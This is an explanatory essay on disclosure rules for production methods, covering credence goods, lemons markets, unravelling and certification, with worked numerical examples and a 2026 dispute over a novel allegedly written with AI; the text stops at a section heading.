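# Must Sellers Disclose How a Good Was Made When Buyers Care? From Food Labels to Machine-Generated Content

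## What does it mean to respect a preference about how something was made?

Many buyers have process preferences, which are preferences about how a good was made, whether or not the method changes the finished good. They pay extra for eggs from cage-free hens or wood from well-managed forests, and some refuse to buy clothes made in sweatshops. Governments have responded with rules that range from laws against false claims to mandatory labels. The debate over these rules is mainly about whether respecting process preferences in a market requires forcing sellers to disclose their methods. Most of the debate has concerned food, but it has spread to books and music since machines began to produce them.

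Suppose two bags of coffee hold beans of the same variety, grown on neighbouring farms and roasted by the same roaster. The importer paid the growers on fair-trade terms for one bag and the lowest price they would accept for the other. The two coffees taste the same, yet some shoppers will pay more for the fair-trade bag. Enough shoppers do so to sustain a trade. Worldwide sales of goods with a fair-trade label reached $260 million in 2002, according to a figure from the movement's own federation cited in *Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004).

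A novel raised the same issue in the autumn of 2026. *C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, had won a best-novel prize from the bookshop chain Fnac (Kalache, 2026, in *Monde du livre*) and was on the first list of sixteen for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. The Goncourt academy removed it in September. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) quotes the academy's view that the book was in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence. Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, then dropped him, and the German house Rowohlt cancelled its edition, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news page from a company that sells AI writing tools. Orélien insists that he wrote the book himself, as RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reports. He also faced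 accusations of plagiarism, and nobody has settled how he worked. But the novel itself was the same when it won the Fnac prize and when the Goncourt academy removed it, and only people's beliefs about its origin had changed.

In both cases the method leaves no trace that a buyer could point to. Many preferences about process, though, are also partly about the product. *Beyond Nutrition and Organic Labels* (Kuchler, Greene and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, classes "raised without antibiotics" as a claim about process alone and nutrition content as a claim about the product alone, but puts "organic" under both headings. A shopper who buys organic carrots may care about the soil, about pesticide residues on the carrots, or about both without ever having separated them. Preferences about process alone are the harder test for a disclosure rule, because nobody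 can defend the rule on grounds of safety or quality.

### What a buyer can check

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can learn about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

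The terms "search", "experience" and "credence" fit single qualities better than whole goods. Kuchler and colleagues call the colour of a cheese a search attribute and the tenderness of a steak an experience attribute. A coffee drinker can see the roast in the shop and taste the bitterness at home, but can't tell from drinking the coffee what the grower earned. A reader can see a novel's length before buying it and judge the quality of the plot by the third chapter or so, but who or what wrote the sentences remains a credence attribute even after the reader finishes the book.

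As Kuchler and colleagues point out, a shopper could visit a farm that advertises humanely raised animals and still lack the knowledge to judge the claim. In the Orélien affair, the professionals could not be sure either. The maker of Pangram, a detection program whose analysis fed the accusations, has no doubt that the text contains AI writing but grants that the results are statistical and carry some uncertainty. Boréal, the seller, had an outside analysis that found AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files. Even so, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), it could not establish exactly how Orélien had used AI, and it said there might never be a definitive answer. A coffee importer at least has invoices, but a publisher may know little more than the reader about how a text was written.

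Darby and Karni's idea is usually applied to expert services, and the literature on food has left part of it out. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, gives the standard example of a mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and repairs it. The mechanic can cheat by prescribing the wrong repair or by charging for one that was never done. Sheldon complains that agricultural economists have studied only the second kind of cheating. They assume that shoppers know what they want and ask whether they receive it. But food buyers also rely on someone else's diagnosis. The "dolphin-friendly" label on tuna rested on a belief that fishing fleets were killing too many dolphins and that different methods would help. Sheldon thinks that diagnosis was correct, but doubts that the official US dietary guidelines always have been. Buyers of fair-trade coffee likewise rely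 on other people for the belief that fair trade helps growers, so their preference can be sincere and still rest on a mistake.

### Hutt's sovereign consumer

The usual argument for respecting buyers' preferences about production methods rests on consumer sovereignty, the principle that buyers' choices should decide what is produced. The phrase is generally traced to the economist William Harold Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, describes Hutt as coining the phrase but concedes that nobody can be certain he invented it, though he certainly made it popular.

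Hutt held that consumers are sovereign because they have a "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" that citizens have not handed over to the state. He modelled this idea on voting. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that every penny in the market gives a right to vote, and economists around Hutt at the London School of Economics liked the comparison. Hutt hoped that people would accept the results of competition if they saw it as impartial, like an election. He set aside, in brackets, the complication that some people have far more money to vote with than others.

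Hutt meant consumer sovereignty as a norm and did not suppose that consumers choose well. Desmarais-Tremblay shows that he deplored the popular taste of his day, accepted that other people shape our desires, and doubted the social value of persuasive advertising. He still held that a free society must tolerate tastes it cannot approve of. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, similarly reads Hutt as caring about who holds power and paying only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency. Later usage is looser. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* also records a descriptive sense, in which the phrase means only that economic activity is ultimately directed at satisfying consumers' wants.

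Hutt's definition does not confine the consumer's power to the physical good. Somebody who refuses a sweatshop shirt is refraining from demanding, and Kysar relies on Hutt when he defends process preferences against lawyers and economists who would disregard them. But the definition does not settle whether a consumer who may refuse any good also has a claim on the seller for the facts that would help her decide, and the metaphor of sovereignty tends to obscure that question. Murray Rothbard complained in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" had misled even the best economists. Jacob Viner, reviewing Hutt's book in 1938, thought the thesis would be more persuasive in the familiar terms of "individual" sovereignty. On Viner's wording, the seller is an individual too and might claim the liberty to keep quiet.

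### Three things that respect could mean

The weakest way to respect a preference is to leave people's choices alone. Nobody forbids a shopper to buy fair-trade coffee or makes her justify wanting it. A seller can respect her preference in this sense by doing nothing, even if no packet in the shop has any information about the growers.

Respect may also mean not deceiving buyers. On this view, a roaster may stay silent but must not print "fair trade" on ordinary beans. But a claim can meet the official definition and still leave most buyers with a false belief. US regulators let a meat company write "natural" on a product that has no artificial ingredients or added colour and is only minimally processed. In a 2015 *Consumer Reports* survey that Kuchler and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of respondents thought the word ruled out artificial growth hormones, which it does not. Silence can also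 mislead when it leaves buyers' usual assumptions uncorrected. Ghostwriting aside, readers have generally assumed that the author named on a novel wrote its sentences. If the author didn't write them, a publisher who prints only the name may create a false belief without making a false statement. A plain packet of coffee seems less likely to mislead, since few people infer anything from it about growers' pay.

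On the most demanding reading, respect means that buyers end up with what they would choose if they knew the facts. A reader might buy a novel that she would have put back had she known that a machine wrote it. Nobody interfered with her and perhaps nobody lied to her, but she paid for something she did not want. Respect for informed preferences gives a reason to tell buyers such facts, while non-interference and honesty do not.

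It is also the hardest of these ideas to pin down, because what a buyer would want "if informed" depends on which facts she is given. Kysar points out a circularity: what buyers want depends partly on what the law lets them learn, so lawmakers cannot infer the right disclosure rule from existing purchases. Shoppers who know nothing about how an animal lived and died reveal no preference about it when they buy, and it is unclear how much they should be told before their choice counts as informed. Sheldon's point about diagnosis applies too. Somebody might pay more for coffee after learning what the grower earned, then change her mind after learning how little of the extra money reached the farm.

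### Four rules

A government can ban false claims and otherwise leave sellers free to describe their methods as they choose. For example, it would punish a coffee roaster who falsely claimed that its coffee was fair trade.

Beyond banning false claims, the law can allow voluntary labels, which are claims about production that a seller may make but need not. This permission matters because officials often decide which production claims sellers may print and on what terms, even when the claims are true. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, approves the claim "raised without antibiotics", which meat companies may use or leave off. Kuchler and colleagues found that firms had each defined the phrase for themselves, so official approval lent credibility to labels with different meanings.

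Certification adds a check by someone other than the seller. From 1898 to 1918 the National Consumers' League, an American campaign group, ran a White Label for garments that workers had sewn in clean and healthful conditions, without overtime or child labour. According to Kysar, it covered sixty producers at its peak. Food with the USDA Organic seal must now come from businesses that submit to an annual inspection, but the seal is optional. In *Labeling Food Processes*, a review of the research, Messer, Costanigro and Kaiser (2017) say that process labels can close the gap between what producers know and what consumers know if there is appropriate outside oversight.

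Finally, the law can compel disclosure. In 1990 the US Congress required manufacturers to put a conspicuous warning on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals. The warning had to name the chemical and the harm, even though the product looked and worked just like one made without it. The Environmental Protection Agency expected buyers to express a preference and makers to look for substitutes. Kysar notes that the label mattered less than expected because the phase-out of the main chemicals went so quickly.

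Voluntary labels and certification leave disclosure to sellers whose methods appeal to buyers. A fair-trade importer, for example, pays for the audit and prints the seal. Compulsory disclosure puts the burden on sellers whose methods buyers may dislike. Which rule is justified depends partly on what "respect" means. If it means leaving buyers' choices alone, it doesn't support any label. If it means honesty, it supports the ban on false claims, and supports compulsory disclosure only where silence itself deceives. If it means concern for informed preferences, it could support voluntary labels, certification or compulsory disclosure, depending on which gets buyers what they would have chosen had they been informed.

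### The argument for compulsion

Set out in full, the case for a compulsory label has five premises.

1. Buyers care how the good was made.
2. They cannot observe the method, before or after they buy.
3. Sellers will not reveal the method unprompted.
4. The benefits of a rule that compels them to reveal it exceed its costs.
5. The preference deserves legal weight.

Therefore the law should compel sellers to disclose the method.

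In the first premise, buyers "care" about how a good was made only if they care enough to affect what they buy or their willingness to pay, the most they would pay for a good or for a feature of it. If a preference appears only when an interviewer asks about it, a label will have little effect on what people buy. The second premise amounts to the claim that the method is a credence attribute. If both are true, buyers cannot act on something that matters to them, and the market may also suffer from the lemons problem, in which better goods disappear because buyers cannot tell them from worse ones.

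The third premise rules out the milder remedies. If fair-trade importers advertise and shoppers draw the right conclusion from an unlabelled packet, shoppers learn nothing new from a compulsory label. Supporters of compulsory disclosure can point to sellers like the novelist Coral Hart. Entangled Text reports that she told the *Guardian* she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, and she advises other authors not to disclose such use. However, she is one seller with an evident motive for silence, and the premise is about whole markets.

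The fourth premise should be about the benefits and costs that a compulsory label adds beyond those of the best milder rule. A compulsory label might do more good than harm, but certification might do even more good at a lower cost.

Surveys and sales figures cannot settle the fifth premise. Hutt's tolerance does not establish it either, because tolerating a taste is much less than making other people speak to serve it. A shopper might care about the religion of the person who baked her bread. She cannot tell from the loaf, the bakery will not volunteer it, and a label would be cheap to print, but most people would still object to requiring the label.

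## What do buyers lose when they cannot see how a good was made?

When buyers care about a method they cannot observe, the good they want may disappear from the market, even if nobody lies to them. The argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which George Akerlof used the example of used cars. He chose it because it was concrete and easy to understand, and did not claim it was realistic.

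### Akerlof's used cars

People who buy a new car don't know whether it will be good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. After driving it for a while, they have a fair idea. If they then sell it, the buyer cannot tell a good car from a lemon and will pay the same for either. That price reflects the average car on offer, which is worth less than a good one, so some owners of good cars keep them. This lowers the average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

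Akerlof built an example in which this continues until no market remains. The quality of the cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to the buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56. Whatever the price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and a buyer values it at only 3*p*/4, so no car is sold. The market fails because the sellers know more than the buyers. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, all the cars could be sold (provided the buyers had enough money), at an average gain of half a unit per car.

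Total collapse is an extreme case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to Akerlof's Nobel prize, describes a market with only two qualities of car. Good cars leave this market if their owners value them at more than an average car is worth to buyers. If lemons are rare, an average car is worth almost as much to buyers as a good one, so the good cars may stay.

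Bai (2023), in *Melons as Lemons*, found this problem in practice in Chinese retail watermelon markets, where sellers knew much more about quality than buyers did and better melons fetched no premium. Buyers could judge a melon once they ate it, but using a good may not reveal how it was made.

### Sellers who choose the method

The problem is worse when sellers choose how to make a good, as farmers and publishers do, than when its quality is already fixed, as with a used car. Georgiadis explains why in the lecture notes *A Simple Model of Reputation*. If buyers expected high quality and paid for it, the seller would save money by cutting quality without their noticing. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay the higher price, so high quality cannot last.

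Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit of a good that sellers can make by a careful method or a cheap one. Fifty care about the method and value a carefully made unit at 10 and a cheaply made one at 4. The other fifty value either kind at 6. A carefully made unit costs 5 to make and a cheaply made one 2, and competition drives prices down to cost.

If buyers can see the method, the fifty who care pay 5 for a careful unit and gain 5 each. The other fifty pay 2 for a cheap unit and gain 4 each. Total surplus, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they cost to make, is 250 + 200 = 450.

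If buyers cannot see the method, a seller who uses the careful method spends 3 more per unit but cannot charge more. So every seller uses the cheap method, and all 100 buyers pay 2. The buyers who don't care how the good was made still gain 4 each, while those who do care gain 2 each. Total surplus falls by 150 to 300, and the buyers who care bear the whole loss.

The outcome depends on whether farmers can choose their method. Suppose half of them could use only the careful method, just as car owners can sell only the car they have, and all farmers sold to buyers who care. A unit picked at random would be worth 7 to these buyers, the average of 10 and 4. Careful farmers could stay in business, since their cost is 5. But if farmers could choose, they would all use the cheap method, because each would keep the 3 saved. Even if the fifty buyers who care valued a careful unit at 100 instead of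 10, sellers would still use the cheap method, and the loss would be far larger.

In this example, hiding or revealing the methods makes no difference to buyers who don't care about them. That may change when there are few sellers. Sheldon describes a market with two firms in which a label shows buyers which firm makes the better good. The firms then compete less fiercely, and poorer buyers pay more for the ordinary good. They also lose the even chance they had of getting the better good at a low price.

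### A missing good and a deceived buyer

Nobody in the example believes anything false. The buyers who care know that every unit is made by the cheap method, and they pay the price of a cheap unit. They would rather buy a good made by the careful method, but nobody makes one. A ban on lying does not directly bring that good back, because no seller is lying. It could help only indirectly, by making a seller's claim to use the careful method believable, and that requires someone who can check what buyers can't.

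Suppose instead that the fifty buyers who care wrongly believe the sellers use the careful method. The sellers charge them 5 per unit, since a lower price would reveal the deception. Each buyer gets a unit they would value at 4 if they knew the truth. Each unit costs 2 to make, so the sellers keep 3.

| | Buyers who care | Other buyers | Sellers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method visible | 250 | 200 | 0 | 450 |
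| Method hidden, nobody deceived | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Method hidden, buyers who care deceived | −50 | 200 | 150 | 300 |

Total surplus is the same with or without deception, because sellers make the same 100 cheap units. But deception moves 150 from the buyers who care to the sellers, and leaves those buyers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Ending the deception would give them the 150 back. They would still be 150 worse off than if they could see the method, unless ending the deception also made honest claims believable.

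Akerlof wrote that the cost of dishonesty includes both what the cheated buyer loses and the loss of honest business that dishonest dealing drives out. He thought the second was the major cost.

The −50 in the table depends on judging a deceived buyer's purchase by what she would have chosen had she known. Somebody might object that she loses nothing if she never finds out, since her coffee tastes the same and she enjoys thinking that the growers were well paid. That objection does not apply to the missing good, because a buyer who knows that nobody sells what she wants is already disappointed.

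Actual markets mix the two cases. The buyer of a plain packet of coffee is closer to facing a missing good, while the reader of a machine-written novel with a person's name on it is closer to being deceived, especially since people often misjudge who or what made a work.

### Why reputation is a weak remedy

Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as ways markets cope with uncertain quality. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. When the production method is hidden, customers who would object to it have no way of knowing that they have a reason to switch.

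Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how much this matters. A seller with a good name can always cut quality, save on costs and live off the name until buyers notice. To make honesty worthwhile, the price has to exceed cost by enough that the seller would be sorry to lose the name. In Shapiro's model the necessary premium is

premium = extra cost of high quality × interest rate ÷ chance of discovery,

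where the interest rate and the chance of discovery are both per selling period.

In the example of the 100 buyers, the extra cost is 3. If the interest rate is 5 per cent and discovery is certain after each sale, the premium is only 0.15, and a careful unit sells for 5.15. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the premium is 15 and the price is 20, twice what the careful unit is worth even to the buyers who care. Those buyers would pay at most 8, because a cheap unit at 2 already gives them a gain of 2. So reputation fails once the chance of discovery falls below one in twenty. Buyers of credence goods cannot find out for themselves, so discovery depends on journalists, whistle-blowers or inspectors.

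A careful producer can go out of business even when every buyer thinks it is probably the careful one. Bonroy and Constantatos (2007), in *On the Use of Labels in Credence Goods Markets*, study two firms whose buyers are unsure which one makes the better good. Suppose buyers value the two methods at 10 and 4, the careful method costs 3 more, and all buyers are 60 per cent sure, correctly, that the first firm is the careful one. Its product is then worth 7.6 to them on average and its rival's 6.4. The difference of 1.2 is less than the extra cost, so the rival can undercut the careful firm and take the whole market at a profit. Buyers would have to be more than 75 per cent sure for the careful firm to compete.

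McCluskey, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, concludes that high-quality credence goods need both repeat purchases and monitoring by a third party. Cason and Gangadharan (1999) found supporting evidence in *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets*, an experiment in which sellers chose the quality of their goods. Reputation and unverified claims sometimes raised quality, but only having an outside body check claims for a fee did so reliably. Sellers' true quality was revealed at the end of each round, which made it easier for reputation to work than in a market where buyers never learn how a good was made.

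### Costs that fall on other people

Buyers often care about how a good was made because the method harms somebody else. Economists call this harm an external cost if the price does not reflect it, as when a factory pollutes a river and pays nothing for the damage. Low wages fit the definition less well, since the worker accepted the pay, but *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* (Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, 2007) includes labour conditions among the social effects of food choices.

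Suppose that each cheap unit in the example does 5 worth of damage to outsiders. When methods are hidden, sellers make 100 cheap units, and the damage of 500 exceeds the surplus of 300. When methods are visible, the buyers who care switch to careful units and the damage falls to 250. The other fifty still buy cheap units, because they gain 4 from each and do not pay for the damage. If they switched too, each would gain 3 less, but outsiders would be spared 5. Total surplus net of damage is −200 with hidden methods and 200 with visible ones, but it would be 300 if every seller used the careful method.

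A tax of 5 on each cheap unit would get the market to 300. The cheap method would then cost the seller 7 and the careful one 5, so every seller would use the careful method even if buyers could not tell which was used. A tax inspector would need to know what happens at the factory, but shoppers would not. Golan and colleagues think labels are better at filling gaps in information than at dealing with external costs, for which taxes, production standards or bans may work better. Their example is a shopper who buys only free-range chicken but cannot end the cooping of chickens while most people keep buying chickens raised in coops.

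Information may fall short even if every buyer cares. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that a buyer who cuts back on a harmful good lowers its price very slightly, and other people respond by buying more. The effect on the price is tiny, but so many people respond to it that the offset stays significant even in a huge market. If supply and demand are equally sensitive to price, giving up one unit reduces total output by only half a unit. Buyers who understand this have less reason to hold back. They consume too much even if they give the harm as much weight as a social planner would. (There is no such offset in the example of the 100 buyers, where the price always equals a fixed cost.)

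In Kaufmann and colleagues' survey of 2,000 American consumers, 54 per cent expected total consumption to change one for one with their own, and 38 per cent expected a smaller effect. Some of the latter group argued that other consumers would offset the change, but many just thought that one person was too small to make a difference. Other buyers may simply not want to take part in something they think is wrong. Accurate information lets such a buyer avoid a sweatshop shirt, even if her refusal helps the workers less than she might hope.

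Fernandes and Valente (2018), in *Does a market with green goods voluntarily internalize externalities?*, combined a hidden production method with an external cost in a laboratory market. Groups of three sellers and three buyers traded for twenty rounds. A "green" unit cost 17.5 pence more to make than a "brown" one, and each brown unit bought cost the other two buyers a combined 35 pence. The buyer got the same direct payoff from either type.

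When buyers could not check sellers' claims, 63.6 per cent of the units they bought were sold as green, but only 10.3 per cent were truly green. By the last round, no seller was offering a truly green unit. Full information raised the truly green share to only 18.1 per cent. Optional certification raised it to 25.8 per cent, though the difference between full information and certification could be due to chance. The gain to society was 81.2 per cent of the maximum when buyers could not check claims, 83.1 per cent with full information and 84 per cent with certification. It would have been 80 per cent if everyone had bought brown units, so the information added very little.

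The experiment probably understates how much people care about actual production methods. Its instructions called the goods A and B, and people may care less about a stranger losing pence than about a caged hen or a polluted river. But most of the buyers who knew exactly what harm a brown unit did, which is as much as any label could have told them, bought it anyway.

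## Will sellers reveal production methods without being told to?

In the example of the 100 buyers, the careful method disappeared because no seller could show that she used it. A seller who could show it would have good reason to, since half her customers would pay up to 8 for a unit that costs her 5. The strongest argument against compulsory labels builds on this incentive. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions all sellers but the worst disclose voluntarily, and buyers correctly conclude that a silent seller is the worst type. Economists call the chain of inference that leads to this result unravelling.

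### Apples in a box

Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. He may not lie, but he may leave the box unlabelled or print only a minimum. If he prints nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by printing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller can do no better than print the true number.

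The argument also works for production methods. Suppose farmers keep hens in four equally common ways, and buyers value a box of eggs from each at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Farmers can prove their method for free. If no farmer discloses, buyers pay the average value of 7 for any box, so farmers whose eggs are worth 10 or 8 do better by disclosing. Buyers then pay only 5 for an unlabelled box, the average of the remaining two values, so farmers whose eggs are worth 6 disclose as well. Buyers now know that an unlabelled box is worth 4, and they would learn nothing new from a compulsory label.

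Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers would disclose quality voluntarily where new sellers can enter freely. He asked whether the same was true of a monopolist who would never meet the same customer twice and so had the strongest motive to mislead. If such a seller made the same vague statement whether his good was excellent or poor, buyers would pay a price between the two values. He would therefore earn more by proving the quality of his good when it was excellent. Buyers can work this out without any past experience of the seller, so they assume the worst quality consistent with a vague statement.

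Milgrom modelled a salesman on commission who knows several facts about his product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In a variant closer to a food packet, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that anything omitted is no better than the least favourable fact reported.

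Both authors assume that sellers tell the truth, either because the law punishes lies or because buyers can check. Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. He thought a broad duty might even do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits would overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts until the disclosures no longer revealed which goods were better. But he warned readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

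### When proof costs money

If each farmer has to pay an inspector 1.5 per box to prove how the hens live, the chain can stop early. When nobody discloses, buyers pay 7. A farmer with eggs worth 10 keeps 8.5 after paying the inspector, so she discloses. A farmer with eggs worth 8 would keep only 6.5, so at first she stays silent. Once the best eggs carry a label, though, the unlabelled ones are worth 6 on average, so she discloses too. That leaves eggs worth 6 and 4, which average 5. A farmer with eggs worth 6 would keep only 4.5 by disclosing, so farmers with the two lowest grades stay silent and buyers cannot tell their eggs apart.

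This outcome depends partly on what buyers suspect. If they assumed that every unlabelled box was worth 4, the farmer with eggs worth 6 would pay the inspector, because she would be left with 4.5 instead of 4, and the buyers' suspicion would be correct. For her to stay silent whatever buyers suspected, proof would have to cost more than 2.

Costly proof can also delay labelling until the method buyers dislike has become common. Suppose buyers value a good at 10 if it is made carefully and 4 if it is made by a cheaper method, and a tenth of the supply is made the cheaper way. Unlabelled goods are then worth 9.4 on average. A careful producer who paid 1.5 for proof would keep only 8.5, so none does. Proof becomes worth buying only when the cheaper method accounts for more than a quarter of the supply, because the average then falls below 8.5. Until then, a producer who switches to the cheaper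 method still collects nearly the full price, which gives others a reason to switch too.

Some claims are too expensive to prove. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. Where sellers cannot prove quality, he suggests warranties. Covering breakdowns costs a maker of reliable cars less than a maker of unreliable ones, and a buyer with a full warranty need not care which kind she has bought. But a warranty has to depend on a later event that both sides can observe. A shirt made in a sweatshop wears out no sooner than any other, so a buyer cannot learn anything about the factory from a warranty against wear.

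Bonroy and Constantatos (2014) point out in *On the Economics of Labels*, a review of the theory, that even firms with well-known brands often pay an outside certifier, because reputation does so little for credence goods. A certifier may be able to confirm that a farm has no cages by visiting it, but some methods leave no such evidence. A novelist could prove that they used an AI system by producing the records, but would struggle to prove that they did not. If producers who use the favoured method cannot prove it, they stay silent along with everyone else, and buyers can infer nothing from an unlabelled good.

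### Sellers who may have nothing to disclose

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a company that packs eggs from many farms may not know how each farm keeps its hens. Milgrom saw that his result required buyers to detect any concealment, as if the salesman could prove that he had reported everything he knew. He suggested dropping this assumption but did not explore what would follow.

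In the example of the four grades of eggs, suppose again that proof is free, but that half the packers have no record of how their hens lived and buyers cannot tell which half. Packers who know their eggs are worth 10 or 8 disclose. Those who know theirs are worth 6 or 4 stay silent, as do the packers without records. Packers without records make up two thirds of the silent group, and their eggs are worth 7 on average. Unlabelled eggs as a whole are therefore worth about 6.33 on average, so a packer with eggs worth 6 would lose money by disclosing.

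Buyers in this market reason correctly but still cannot tell which packers are hiding something. A law that required packers to disclose what they knew would expose those who hide bad news. But the half with no records would have nothing to disclose unless the law also required them to find out how their goods were made, which could cost far more than printing a label.

### Better producers who prefer not to be known

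In Grossman's model, a seller gains whenever buyers learn that his good is better than they thought. That may not be true when the seller has a competitor. Bonroy and Constantatos show that even the better of two producers may refuse a free and perfectly reliable label, because the label would set off a price war.

In a numerical example of their model, one firm makes a good by a careful method that costs 9 per unit, and the other uses a cheap method that costs nothing. Each of 100 buyers values a carefully made unit at 20 and a cheaply made one at 10. The buyers know that one firm uses the careful method but disagree about which. Their opinions are spread evenly from certainty that it is one firm to certainty that it is the other.

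Without a label, each firm has customers who trust it and will pay a high price. The careful firm charges 16 and sells to 35 buyers, and the cheap firm charges 13 and sells to 65. A label shows buyers which firm is careful, so the cheap firm will cut its price to as low as zero to keep its customers. The careful firm can then charge no more than 10, the difference in value between the two goods. At that price it wins every buyer but earns only 1 on each sale.

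| | Careful firm's price | Careful firm's profit | Cheap firm's price | Cheap firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 16 | 245 | 13 | 845 |
| Label | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the label, the careful firm nearly triples its sales but loses more than half its profit, so neither firm wants it. Buyers have good reason to want it, because without it 65 of them pay 13 for something worth 10 to them. Bonroy and Constantatos conclude that such cases require a compulsory label.

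The careful firm refuses the label only under narrow conditions. The extra value of the careful method has to exceed its extra cost, but by less than about 41 per cent, and buyers' opinions about which firm is which have to differ widely. The table's figures fall within that range, with an extra value of 10 and an extra cost of 9. In the example of the 100 buyers, the careful method was worth 6 more to those who cared and cost 3 more, a gap wide enough that the careful firm in this model would always want the label. If the careful method's extra cost exceeds its extra value, neither firm ever wants the label, but informed buyers would choose the cheap method anyway.

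The result also depends on all buyers valuing the careful method equally. When some will pay more for quality than others, a label can let each firm focus on its own customers and so weaken competition, as in the two-firm market that Sheldon describes. A label can also weaken competition when there are more firms. In their later review, Bonroy and Constantatos explain that a label splits one market into two. If two of ten firms are careful, each careful firm competes with nine others before the label and has only one close rival afterwards. The cheap firms still face pressure from the careful ones but put less pressure on them in return. So this reason for silence is more plausible for two large brands than for thousands of coffee growers.

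Good producers may also stay silent when buyers want different things from a product. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, study goods with several attributes and find that, for some patterns of preference, a firm may not disclose its quality, high or low, even when disclosure is free. Unravelling requires buyers to agree on which silent seller is the worst, and shoppers who care about different aspects of production may not agree.

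*When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory Disclosure Backfires* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021) describes how sellers may avoid a label because using one could make shoppers suspect poor quality. The paper considers shoppers who buy organic food for its taste or healthiness, which they could judge for themselves with some effort. A label may persuade them not to make that effort, which most benefits sellers of poor food. Shoppers may therefore suspect a seller who goes to the trouble of labelling. If judging the food takes little effort, the market can settle into a state where no seller uses a label. This does not apply to a credence attribute, such as coffee growers' pay, which shoppers cannot judge for themselves.

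### Buyers who overlook silence

This reasoning assumes that buyers think about why a seller has said nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever she had learned. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about senders who disclosed nothing.

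Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so senders who kept quiet generally had good reason to think it would work. Receivers' actions also fitted their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than chose carelessly.

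A large enough group of such buyers can stop the unravelling even when proof is free. Return to the four grades of eggs, and suppose that farmers can charge each buyer whatever she is willing to pay. Seventy per cent of buyers assume that an unlabelled box is average and pay 7, while the rest reason correctly. A farmer with eggs worth 6 now does better by staying silent, as does a farmer with eggs worth 4. The careful reasoners work this out and pay 5 for an unlabelled box, so the farmers receive 6.4 on average. The credulous buyers pay 7 for eggs that are worth 5 on average. (Farmers with eggs worth 8 or 10 still disclose, because even a credulous buyer offers only 7 for an unlabelled box.)

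Buyers' credulity also changes the moral case for mandatory disclosure, because most buyers here have a false belief about unlabelled eggs and sellers profit from it. Honesty alone could therefore justify a duty to disclose.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among players who did not receive repeated feedback, so the finding probably applies better to production methods than to qualities that buyers can judge through use. But shoppers have sources of information that players in a laboratory lack. Newspapers report on farming, and a producer of cage-free eggs can advertise that the unlabelled eggs on the next shelf probably come from caged hens.

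Buyers also have to know that there is something to ask about. Grossman notes in a footnote that if buyers care about a few specific facts, they can ask the seller and draw their own conclusions from a refusal. He saw more use for a disclosure law where buyers do not know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Most well-known process preferences concern specific facts, such as whether hens were caged, so his theorem should apply to them. A method that few buyers have heard of is more like a hidden defect. Before AI systems could write passable fiction, readers had no reason to wonder why a novel's cover did not say that its author was human.

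### The record outside the laboratory

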